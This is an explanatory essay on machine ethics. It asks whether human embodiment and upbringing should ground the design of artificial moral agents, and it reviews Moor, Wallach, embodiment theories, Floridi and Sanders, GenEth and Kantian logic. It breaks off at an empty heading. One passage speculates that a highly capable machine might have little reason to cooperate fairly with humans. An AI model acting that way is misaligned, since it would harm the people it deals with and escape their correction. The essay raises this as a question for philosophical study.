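# Can human moral practice, with its bodies and social ties, ground the design of artificial moral agents?

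## What machine ethics tries to build, and three ways human practice could ground it

Researchers in machine ethics try to design artificial moral agents and ask whether it can be done. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes morally significant decisions by itself and was designed to make them well. It may be a robot or a program with no body. The field took shape in the early 2000s out of a practical worry that engineers were handing decisions to software that would meet situations nobody had foreseen. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) begins with driverless trains, which already ran in Paris and Copenhagen. If such a train were out of control, with five workers on one track and a child on the other, should its computer take account of who was on each track?

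In their other, more ordinary example, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and had his credit card refused at a petrol pump because the card company's computer flagged a purchase so far from home as suspicious. He telephoned the company, and a human employee listened to his story and lifted the block. The stakes were low, but the same kind of system might one day refuse somebody an operation. Researchers in machine ethics ask how much of what the employee did a machine could do, and whether it would have to resemble the employee to do it.

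### Agents, patients and moral practice

A moral agent, in the full sense, acts for moral reasons and can answer for what it does. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, quotes a more detailed definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, under which a moral agent can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and someone could in principle build a machine that was an agent of some sort but not a patient.

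Moral practice is what people do to live morally with one another, and most of it is undramatic. Suppose Ruth promises her neighbour Sam a lift to a hospital appointment. On the morning of the appointment, she accepts an extra shift and forgets to tell him. He misses the appointment and has to wait six weeks for another. When he complains, Ruth says that she needed the money. Sam answers that he would have understood about the shift, but he minds having sat by the window for an hour when she could have phoned. Ruth sees that he is right. She apologises, offers to drive him next time, and spends her lunch break asking the clinic about cancellations. Sam is distant with her for about a week, then lets it go.

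In this quarrel, Ruth and Sam both rely on the rule that people should keep promises. Ruth also has to see which feature of the case matters most, and she gets it wrong at first. Sam's resentment and Ruth's guilt, which philosophers call reactive attitudes, show each of them how seriously the other takes the matter. Ruth learned long ago, probably from being made to do it, that an apology comes with some effort to put things right. She answers for what she did, first in words and then by running errands.

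Moral philosophers have tried to explain in general terms what makes Ruth's conduct wrong. A utilitarian judges an action by how much well-being it produces for everyone it affects. A Kantian, following Immanuel Kant, asks whether Ruth acted on a principle everyone could adopt and treated other people as more than tools for her own ends. A virtue ethicist, in the tradition of Aristotle, asks what a person of good character, honest and considerate, would have done in her place.

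### How much of an agent?

The philosopher James Moor's 2009 magazine article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* presents a classification that he first published in 2006 and that much of the field still uses. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation does good or harm, whether or not anybody intended it, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical precautions built into its design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical information in a situation, work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict, and decide what to do on that basis. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts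 about something).

Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit ethical agents because full ones may never exist and implicit ones would be too modest a goal. He answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics by pointing to chess programs, which have no awareness of the game but play well because they receive the information they need and process it properly. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas, as Allen and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear specification of the task of behaving morally.

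The scheme has other difficulties. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines an agent, so one can reasonably doubt whether an autopilot is one at all. Machine ethicists also disagree about which class to aim for. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) reports this disagreement among its own co-authors. Two of them, Susan and Michael Anderson, see it as an advantage that their machines fall short of full agents, because they do not want a machine that can act unethically and they want the people who built it to be blamed for its failures.

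Current debates rely mostly on a simpler distinction, between functional morality and full moral agency. A system has functional morality if it reliably does what is morally acceptable, whether or not it understands what it does or can bear responsibility for it. A full moral agent acts for moral reasons and is answerable for its actions, as a normal human adult is. The term "functional morality" comes from Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology ethics who often wrote with Allen. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, starts with simple devices in narrow settings, where the designers can list every situation in advance and program a response to each. He calls this operational morality. Once a machine has more freedom and meets more varied situations, its designers can no longer list them all, and the machine must assess the moral side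 of its options for itself. Wallach calls this functional morality and places it well below genuine moral agency.

Allen and colleagues argue that functional morality is worth building even if a machine cannot be blamed for what it does. A toaster that catches fire is blameless, and a robot that does harm in ignorance may be too, but its blamelessness does not protect the people it might hurt. The three researchers therefore set out to make machines act "as if" they were moral agents. They left open whether a machine could ever be one, a question on which they disagreed.

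### Where the machine's decisions come from

Designs also differ in how the ethics gets into the machine. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach drew the division that most later writers adopted. A top-down approach derives the machine's decisions from rules or an ethical theory stated in advance. A bottom-up approach lets the machine learn moral behaviour from examples, experience or correction. A hybrid approach combines the two.

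MedEthEx, a program that gave advice on dilemmas in medical ethics, worked top-down from four accepted principles: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy, and be just. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, worked bottom-up, training a small neural network to label one-line cases, such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved", as acceptable or unacceptable. According to Wallach, the results were mixed and suggested that the network would need some top-down principles to become accurate or to explain its verdicts.

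A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train one, a programmer runs a procedure that repeatedly adjusts these strengths until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. What the network learns is spread across the connection strengths rather than written as explicit rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Its developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers.

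Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, recast the old division between top-down and bottom-up approaches as a continuum. They put training from human feedback at the bottom-up end because the feedback does not directly state a moral principle. They favour the middle of the range, such as learning systems that also work under moral constraints or written instructions, because they think learning makes a machine adaptable and explicit principles keep it controllable. Virtue ethics may already belong in the middle. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, treats the virtues as a hybrid because one can write down what honesty is, but on Aristotle's view people become honest by practising.

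Language models are hard to place in Moor's classes. In 2009 he could find explicit ethical agents only in films and novels. A current model can pick out what matters in Ruth's case, weigh the shift against the promise and justify its verdict. That is roughly what he asked for, and he expressly allowed that a machine might acquire these abilities by training a neural net. But Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the explicit agent as one whose moral premises appear directly in its programming or its reasoning, and nobody can inspect a language model's parameters and find a premise about promises. Whether the model counts as an explicit agent depends on whether the class is defined by a machine's abilities or by how it produces its judgments.

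Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models have no moral agency and proposes ten tests of their behaviour, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction. Recent papers mostly deny that language models have full moral agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current models have moral competence in the strong sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model maps inputs to outputs by learned probabilities and never commits itself to anything. Its answers vary between runs only because the program draws at random from those probabilities, which Keshet does not count as choosing.

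### Having a body, and being alive

A language model on a server has no body in the ordinary sense. Whether putting one in a robot would help depends on what embodiment means. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found six meanings in the research literature, the loosest of which requires only that a thing and its surroundings can affect each other. A granite outcrop in Antarctica meets this condition because the wind wears at the rock and the rock diverts the wind. For moral purposes, it is enough to distinguish three grades of embodiment.

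At the lowest grade, a machine has sensors and motors. It takes readings from the world, computes, and moves. A self-driving car does this, and its computing could be exactly the same kind as that of a machine that never moves.

In the middle grade, the body shapes the thinking. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, hold that an agent's shape, materials, sensors and actuators are part of what makes any cognition possible. Ziemke gives the example of a small wheeled robot used to model how crickets find one another by sound. Its builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the internal processing it needed to respond to the right frequencies. A more ambitious version of the idea is that human concepts also depend on the body. If people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects such as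 cups and branches, a robot without a hand might never fully understand the phrase.

The highest grade is a living body, which has to keep itself going and can die. Ziemke draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to explain how such a body differs from a robot. An organism continually produces its own components, as a body replaces its cells; they called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A robot's parts are made by people and other machines, its actions serve a purpose outside itself, and its rules began as its designers' rules. Ziemke accepts that robots can now learn and adapt, but he argues that no one can give a system an organism's kind of autonomy from outside. *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* adds feeling to the contrast, since a living body regulates and senses itself, and its dealings with the world grow out of that.

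By this measure, most of today's robots have the lowest grade of embodiment. A few, like the cricket robot, partly reach the middle grade, but none is alive. Ziemke's argument concerns what engineers can make now, and he leaves room for future artificial systems that really do produce themselves, perhaps out of self-repairing materials. He also doesn't think that life alone explains very much. Bacteria are alive, so whatever is special about human thought must come from something more. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* objects that simply equating mind with life rules out artificial minds for lack of the right biology, which settles the question many researchers wanted to investigate before they can start.

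Social embedding is separate from having a body. A being is socially embedded if it grew up among others and takes part in a community that teaches and enforces its norms. Ruth is embedded, which is why Sam's complaint affects her. A robot that greets museum visitors has a body and deals with people, but nobody raised it, and it has no standing among the visitors to lose by treating them badly.

### The blueprint, necessity and standard claims

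The suggestion that human moral practice should "ground" the design of artificial moral agents conflates three claims. The blueprint claim is that human moral practice is the best source of ideas for designing such machines. The necessity claim is that nothing can be a moral agent without a body and a social life like ours. The standard claim is that human moral practice determines what counts as a right decision by a machine. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

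Allen and colleagues come close to holding the blueprint claim alone, but they are tentative about it. They suggest that imitating how children develop a moral sense might be the most practical route to machine ethics, though they add that the process is not very reliable in children. They do not require the machine to have a human-like body or upbringing. They also doubt that matching people is good enough. In one test they discuss, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine did, and the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance would predict. A machine that was noticeably kinder than people would therefore fail.

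A hospital engineer could accept the necessity claim, that only a living creature raised among others can be a moral agent, without using human practice as a standard of what is right or a source of design ideas. She has seen staff give some patients less pain relief out of prejudice, so she doesn't treat what people do as the measure of what is right. She also thinks that nothing she builds will be an agent, so rather than look to moral practice for a design, she decides to build a drug pump with a hard limit on the dose, which is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Keshet's position is easy to confuse with hers because he also denies that language models are moral agents. But his reason is that they lack commitment and thoughts of their own, and it would take a further argument to show that only a body and an upbringing could supply these.

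An insurance company might hold only the standard claim. It tests its claims-handling software by comparing the verdicts with those of a large panel of ordinary people, and it does not care whether the software is an agent or works anything like a human mind. Brophy comes close to this position when he asks whether a system reliably approximates how a human moral agent would act. But he also wants systems to contribute to moral progress beyond what was in their training data, which a machine can hardly do if existing practice is the final standard. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point to a reason for rejecting the standard claim altogether. "Human values" can mean either what people actually prefer or ethical principles that can be reasonably defended, and finding out what people prefer does not establish which principles are defensible.

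Different evidence also bears on each claim. If engineers built a machine with no body and no upbringing that behaved well for years among many kinds of people, the blueprint claim would look much weaker. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the machine had functional morality but was still not an agent. Respectable people kept slaves for centuries, which is evidence against the standard claim but does not settle whether an engineer should study how those same people taught their children to keep promises.

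## The argument that humans are the only working model of a moral agent

People who think a moral machine would need a body and an upbringing usually start from the one case everybody knows. Nobody has built a full moral agent, but human families raise them all the time, so it seems sensible to find out how families do it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The only full moral agents anyone knows of are human beings.
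2. Every one of them became a moral agent by growing up in a living body, among people who raised them and held them to shared norms.
3. Nobody has an independent theory of what else would be enough to produce a moral agent.
4. So designers who want to make a full moral agent should reproduce the body, the upbringing and the social life.

The weak version of the conclusion is that copying these conditions is a designer's best bet until somebody finds the missing theory. The strong version, the necessity claim, is that nothing without them could be a moral agent. The three premises support at most the weak version. Similarly, a brewer who knew nothing about yeast did well to keep using her old barrel, because the wood held yeast from the last batch, but she would have been wrong to conclude that nobody could make beer in a new one. To defend the strong version, someone would have to show that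 nothing could replace these conditions, and according to the third premise, nobody has the theory needed to show that.

Companies are a possible exception to the first premise, because they have no bodies or childhoods. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out that company law in several countries treats them as agents. People also blame a company for an oil spill and expect it to make amends. But the people who make a company's decisions have bodies and had childhoods, so companies do not show that moral agency can arise without any embodied beings.

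### What the defenders want to copy

Writers who want machines to be more like human moral agents disagree about which feature of human agents matters. For Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, it is character. Their chapter *Moral machines* (2020) criticises the usual approach to "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people value. Researchers in that field often use utility functions, which give every possible outcome a number, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected number. Wallach and Vallor object that utility functions, goals and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves. A burglar has goals and preferences too, and a utility function can represent his choices as well as a nurse's. It could represent Ruth as somebody who put a low number on Sam's morning, but that would leave out that she had promised and that she was inconsiderate.

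They conclude that only something like virtue or moral character could assure people that AI at or above human level was safe and beneficial. They call this "embodied virtue", meaning virtue that is part of one's character, so the claim does not by itself require a robot. It also doesn't rule out that engineers could build a character out of utility functions. A single utility function has no ethical significance, but neither does a single neuron, and Ruth's conscience depends on billions of them.

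DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, requires a moral agent to have a body, learning, empathy and a built-in orientation towards the good. She argues that it needs a body because it must have real effects in the physical world and adapt to their consequences. It must learn by changing how it decides, as well as by taking in new facts. Empathy allows it to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes in to help, and to work out what the toddler needs. She does not require consciousness, a soul or a human shape. The body may be far from the computer that makes the decisions, or spread over several places.

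These allowances greatly weaken the requirement. A program that runs on a server and controls the valves of a city's water supply has physical effects and receives readings of them, so it seems to have a body in DeBaets's sense. Her condition rules out programs that act only in a simulated world, but few that anyone would use to run a water supply.

Roboticists at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa want to copy much more. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, compare two ways of making a robot that can work alongside people. In one, engineers connect a robot's sensors and motors to a foundation model, meaning a language model or a similar network trained on images or recordings. In the other, they build a "baby" robot with a few basic abilities, and the people who will work with it educate it through shared activity.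 When the baby robot pushes a cup and sees it fall, it gets evidence about causes, whereas a model trained on other people's recordings receives mainly correlations. In support, the three roboticists cite research in which four-year-olds experimented to find out what causes what. They also cite a 2024 talk by Dieter Fox, who works on robot learning, about robot arms that were trained on extensive demonstrations but could perform far worse after a change as small as a new pattern on the tablecloth.

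Sandini and colleagues leave ethics aside, but Morasso (2026) extends the contrast to it in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*. He calls foundation models "ethically agnostic" however much information they have absorbed, and he regards embodied cognition as indispensable to the human inclination to ethics. He rejects both slanting the training data towards ethical behaviour and attaching a system of values to the finished model as unreliable remedies in a machine that acts entirely on its own. He would rather have robots develop through bodily experience and education among people, preferably on neuromorphic chips, which imitate how a brain computes.

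Morasso offers no experiments, and he and his two colleagues had estimated that both kinds of robot were decades away from practical use. The tablecloth is also weak evidence about ethics. It suggests that a robot needs physical experience to handle objects well, but a surgeon can be skilled with her hands and still treat her staff badly. Morasso also holds the two approaches to different standards. He objects that nobody can guarantee that training will make a foundation model ethical, but nobody can guarantee that people will become wise either, since he thinks this requires careful education by others and institutions that allow it.

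Another proposal is to copy human mortality in artificial agents. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that things matter to people partly because their time is limited. It tentatively suggests that robust alignment might emerge only in something that experiences such conditions itself.

### One example with too many features

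For this purpose, several billion people amount to roughly one case, because they all inherited the same kind of body from common ancestors and other people looked after every one of them in infancy. They also all have livers and need sleep, and nobody proposes building a robot with a liver. A defender of the argument who picks out the body and the upbringing but ignores the liver must already have some idea of what makes moral agency possible. That idea is at least the beginning of the theory that, according to the third premise, nobody has. Once she states it, she has to defend it on its merits, and the fact that humans are the only example gives it little support.

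Comparing people with one another can rule out some supposed requirements for moral agency. Some people paralysed from birth are full moral agents, so moral agency does not depend on walking or grasping. DeBaets observes that people with developmental disabilities who do not speak can still lead fully moral lives, and takes this as evidence that moral agency is not a matter of sheer intelligence. But every person has a living body, so these comparisons cannot test whether moral agency requires one. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that a body matters because it helps a person form a concept of herself and of the boundary between herself and the world. If so, a simulated body might work as well, but comparing humans would not show this.

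The history of flight is a common comparison. For centuries, would-be flyers strapped wings to their arms and jumped off towers, and most failed. They had copied the most conspicuous part of a bird. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley recognized that a flapping wing both holds a bird up and drives it forward, and that a machine could use a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested some two hundred small model wings in a wind tunnel, and two years later they flew. Their aircraft had curved wings like a bird's, but the wings had no feathers and did not flap. Most of the mathematical theory of lift came later, but Cayley and the Wrights knew what a wing had to do and could measure how well a given wing did it.

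Flight therefore counts against the strong version of the argument, since the only working models of heavier-than-air flight had features that flight did not need. A defender of the weak version can answer that nobody has yet separated the functions that make up moral agency, as Cayley separated lift from thrust. Researchers have no agreed measure of moral agency to use as engineers used wind tunnels, and it would be unethical to raise children in isolation to see what they lacked.

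That is a fair answer, but the tower jumpers are a problem for the weak version too. The brewer kept the yeast without knowing it was there because she repeated a process that had worked before, in the same barrel. The jumpers made an imitation out of different materials and had to guess which resemblances mattered. Engineers who give a robot a childhood are in the jumpers' position, because they can copy only the parts they have noticed and know how to build.

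### Bees, chimpanzees and digital organisms

Other social animals provide some comparisons that humans alone cannot. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, ranks bees, chimpanzees and humans by the range of moral reasons they respond to and how precisely they respond. He uses "moral reason" broadly, so another creature's need can be a moral reason even for an animal with no concept of morality. A worker bee gives up reproducing, feeds the hive and dies defending it, but it does these things rigidly and cannot adapt to a new kind of moral situation.

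Chimpanzees respond with anger to cheating and with sympathy to injury. They remember who their reliable allies are and have some grasp of what others want. Gudmunsen repeats the philosopher Philip Kitcher's description of a chimpanzee about to strip and eat the leaves from a branch with an ally nearby. It hesitates, then stiffly holds out a small bunch of leaves with its face turned away. Humans also have biological impulses and emotions, but they have concepts and language too. They can tell guilt from fear, work out that a principle about suffering applies to animals they have never met, and keep to a rule even when they feel nothing in particular.

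Bees have bodies and a highly organised society. Chimpanzees also have emotions and a long childhood, but most people would not call them full moral agents. Gudmunsen's threshold, which is what an average human responds to, is hard for a chimpanzee to meet, but people don't expect chimpanzees to keep promises either. So a body, an upbringing and a social life are not enough, even together. The most obvious thing these animals lack is conceptual language, which has evolved only once. Gudmunsen remarks that nobody can isolate the conditions that produced it from a single case. The comparison also can't show whether an agent could do without a body or company, because bees, chimpanzees and humans all have both.

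Gudmunsen accepts only the weak version of the argument. He claims that human capacities are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, for responding to moral reasons as well as humans do, and that a designer who wants the best chance of success should aim for all of them. But he wants to copy a different part of human history, evolution. He thinks a moral agent must be responsible for its actions, and that a machine generally can't be if its actions trace back to its designers' choices. He would therefore let digital organisms evolve in a simulated world, where they vary at random and the better adapted leave more descendants. He thinks such organisms could well reach the level of chimpanzees, and gives them a lower but still significant chance of reaching ours. He concedes that whoever sets up the simulation also makes choices, and that careless ones could undermine the organisms' autonomy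 in the same way.

Gudmunsen considers robots a dead end for this purpose, because engineers have to design them specifically for the physical world and they cannot mutate freely. He recommends software without a physical body or human teachers. Morasso, who also took humans as the model, recommended both. Humans both evolved and grew up, so their example does not support one recommendation over the other.

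### Whether a body would make a machine good

A machine built to be a moral agent could still be wicked. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine that shared our condition would broadly share our values. He is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paper clips as its only goal. Cruz accepts that such a machine is logically possible but considers it unlikely, because he thinks any machine with the open-ended intelligence of a human would need a body, or would at least have to perceive and think as if it had one.

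It would then face three conditions that, in his view, gave rise to human morality:

- Resources are finite, so it would have to reckon with others who wanted the same things.
- It could not flourish fully without cooperating with other intelligent beings.
- It would live among tools, writing and customs that it shared with others, and it could not use them without learning how those others did things.

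Cruz expects that the values of such machines would vary no more than human values do.

Disembodied systems have become much more capable since Cruz wrote. Sandini and colleagues, who also think the body is important, report that judges in a recent conversation test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human over 70% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. Cruz could reply that conversation is only a small part of intelligent life. He also argues that we would not recognize an intelligence if its goals were too far from ours. But that makes his conclusion true partly by definition, and a machine could do a lot of harm whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

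Human history is a bigger difficulty. Every slave trader had a body, grew up among other people and had to share limited resources. Cruz admits that people routinely do immoral things, and he promises only that machines would be as aligned with us as we are with one another. His three conditions help explain why that is not much of a promise. Scarcity forces an agent to take account of its rivals, but Cruz lists conflict and deception as ways of doing so, alongside dividing the resource. Cooperation can be directed against outsiders. Gudmunsen reports that Kitcher and the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggest competition between groups of early humans helped make cooperation and language worthwhile. If they are right, some of the pressures that made people loyal to their own group may also have made them dangerous to strangers. Having a body even helps with cruelty, since a torturer knows from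 experience what hurts. Cruz's conditions explain why creatures like us face questions about fairness and trust, but they don't determine how an agent will answer them.

These pressures might also affect machines less than they affect people. People depend on one another partly because they start out helpless and nobody is strong enough to manage alone for long. Cruz notes that engineers need not build machines that start out helpless and need parents. A robot that could order its own spare parts and outthink everyone it dealt with might have little reason to cooperate with humans on fair terms. DeBaets doubts that clever machines would become moral on their own, and wants designers to deliberately orient them towards the good. That seems more prudent, whether or not the machine has a body.

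### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, would reject the argument's first premise, because by their criteria many moral agents are not human. They consider something an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A program that arranges lifts for hospital patients could meet all three criteria. It is interactive if it responds when a patient books, autonomous if it revises the next day's routes overnight without prompting, and adaptable if it changes how it plans routes after a run of missed appointments.

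Whether the program has them depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. The hospital's receptionist sees routes change with no prompting. A technician who includes the computer's clock in her description sees the program respond to a signal at two in the morning, so for her the change is not autonomous.

Floridi and Sanders define moral goodness similarly, by a threshold on features the observer has chosen. If the threshold is that no patient should wait more than an hour, the program is good as long as all its actions stay within the limit, and evil if any action breaks it. It does not need free will, feelings or any mental states, and nobody has to hold it responsible. They call this "mind-less morality", and they allow that animals and organisations can be moral agents too. They accept that counting artificial agents as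 moral agents is a drawback of their approach.

The natural reply is that the first premise concerns full moral agents, whereas Floridi and Sanders deliberately set responsibility aside. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense from software engineering, where questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), only humans qualify if a moral agent is something that people should hold to account. On this reading, the lift program has functional morality at most, so it cannot be a counterexample to the first premise.

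Floridi and Sanders could say that they changed the subject on purpose, because a hospital has to correct a program that strands patients whether or not the program has a mind. They could add that critics cannot disqualify the program as a moral agent just by looking inside it, since a neuroscientist who examined Ruth closely enough would also find signals and responses where Sam sees a decision.

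This defence works for deciding which systems to monitor, but it gives no reason to think the program acts for moral reasons. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents, and asks whether designers could ever stop being responsible for what a program did if it rewrote itself. The lift program's threshold raises a similar question. The hospital's managers decided that an hour was the longest acceptable wait, and the program can meet that limit without being able to consider whether an hour is too long for a frail man.

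## Rule-based and theory-driven systems, and the claim that morality cannot be codified

The hospital managers' one-hour limit is a small moral rule, and a purely top-down system makes every decision by rules of that kind. Graff (2024), a philosopher who doubts that such rules can be enough, writes their general form as:

F1, …, Fn → A

The machine does action A whenever it finds all the types of morally relevant feature from F1 to Fn. His example is a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. One of its rules might be to alert a patient's family if he refuses a medicine and going without it raises his risk of a fatal disease. Rules can also govern other rules, such as one that cancels the machine's duty to keep a promise once the person it made the promise to releases it.

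The features have to be types because a finite list of rules must cover patients whom the programmer will never meet. Someone or something must also identify these features in each situation. A camera delivers only pixels, so another part of the robot must work out that a man who has turned his face to the wall is refusing his pills. Graff points out that a nurse who enters this information instead has done a crucial part of the moral work herself.

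Machine ethicists soon tried more ambitious designs than a flat list of rules. Three of these designs, from 2006 to 2014, are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems they ran into still arise.

### Duties as numbers

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built a robot for Graff's situation more than a decade before he wrote about it. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. In 2010 they programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered the time of each dose, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much benefit the patient would lose, and how soon. The robot used these figures to keep recalculating how far its options satisfied or violated three duties: to prevent harm,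 to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. It could accept a patient's refusal of a mild painkiller. But if he refused a drug he badly needed, waiting scored worse on preventing harm as the hours passed, until the robot contacted the doctor.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that derives a principle for any such task from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. The car has five duties, and each of its options gets a score on each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, which the car infers from the destination in its navigation system:

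| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | +1 | −2 |

From six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses, and the car should take control if the differences satisfy any one of them. Three clauses require a gain of at least 1 on staying in lane, preventing collisions or preventing harm, and there is none here. Another requires a gain of at least 1 on the speed limit and a loss of no more than 1 on preventing harm. It fails because the gain and the loss are both 2. The remaining clause allows a loss of no more than 1 on autonomy, and here the loss is 2. The car therefore does not take control. For a driver who is far over the limit with no apparent excuse,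 the differences are −2 on autonomy, +4 on the speed limit and 0 on preventing harm. These satisfy the speed-limit clause, so the car takes control.

GenEth begins with a principle that makes every action preferable to every other. As an ethicist enters cases and verdicts, the program raises the principle's minimum scores until it no longer allows any of the wrong choices. If raising them would also exclude a right choice, the program adds a clause. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. The list of features can therefore grow; the speed limit and imminent harm were added only with the hospital case.

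The verdicts come from ethicists because, as Anderson and Anderson (2007) argue in *Machine Ethics*, making ethical decisions every day does not make someone an expert in ethics. To test GenEth, they asked five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, pressing patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This result is less impressive than it sounds because about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is about 85%.

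Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. They probably could, but they would then be identifying those features for the ethicists, which is a large part of the ethicists' job. A hospital porter who is late for his shift would also have a hospital set as his destination. If the car scored his journey like the one in the table, it would let him speed unless someone had already anticipated such a case.

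### Kant's test as a program

A designer who followed Kant might hope to do without the ethicists' list. Kant's test applies to a maxim, which has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Acting on a maxim is wrong if one could not, without contradiction, will that everybody acted on it. The test looks like a consistency check, which computers do well, and it includes no list of right or wrong actions.

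In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways to mechanise Kant's test, though he did not build any of them. A program could look for a contradiction in a maxim, but it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims and allow nearly everything else. It could also use common-sense rules that allow for exceptions, so that new information could make it withdraw a conclusion. Or it could treat moral deliberation as revising a whole set of beliefs to keep them coherent. The second and third options reintroduce much of the content that Kant's test seemed to make unnecessary.

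Logicians have since made progress. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic that derives moral verdicts from maxims, and works through the case of Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a promise she does not intend to keep. The proof needs three background facts. Somebody else also wants money to travel. A promise to repay gets a person the money only if the lender believes it. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof then runs as follows:

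1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to repay.
2. Since somebody else wants money to travel, that person makes a false promise too.
3. Lenders in that world therefore do not believe promises to repay.
4. So Karli's own promise would not get her the money.
5. But by acting on her maxim, Karli treats the promise as a way of getting the money. She wills both that it works and that it does not, so her maxim is impermissible.

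Olson did not have to enter a rule against lying. His logic also accounts for the agent's purpose, so it permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life. A bare rule against harm would forbid the operation until somebody added an exception.

The result depends heavily on the background facts, though. Taken literally, the third one means that a single false promise anywhere would stop everybody from believing promises, but in reality people keep lending after they hear of a swindle. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional failures and that his logic will need to express "few" and "most". But if lenders stop believing promises only when most are false, the verdict on Karli may depend on how many people happen to want money for travel, which seems to have nothing to do with whether she should deceive Jan. The logic also produces an odd result about helping. Olson proves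 that Karli may not refuse all help to others in order to have free time, then derives from this an obligation which, on his own reading of the symbols, is to help somebody *in order to* have free time.

A bigger gap is that somebody has to supply the maxim. Olson admits that the program might permit Karli's murder of Jan if it were entered as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". Ruth could exploit the same weakness without lying. "I will take extra shifts to earn money" passes easily, since extra shifts would still pay if everyone who needed money took them. "I will break a promise to a neighbour without telling him, to earn money" would probably fail. Both maxims describe what she did that morning, but she would have to see already that the promise mattered to choose the second. Olson notes that philosophers who defend Kant's test have argued that describing an act correctly probably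 requires moral judgement.

Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, replies to a different objection, that a machine can't meet Kant's standards for a moral agent. He argues that it doesn't have to, because developers can use the test to form and check the maxims that govern a system's actions whether or not the system is an agent. This is reasonable for functional morality, but someone or something still has to describe the action well.

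### Robots that predict consequences

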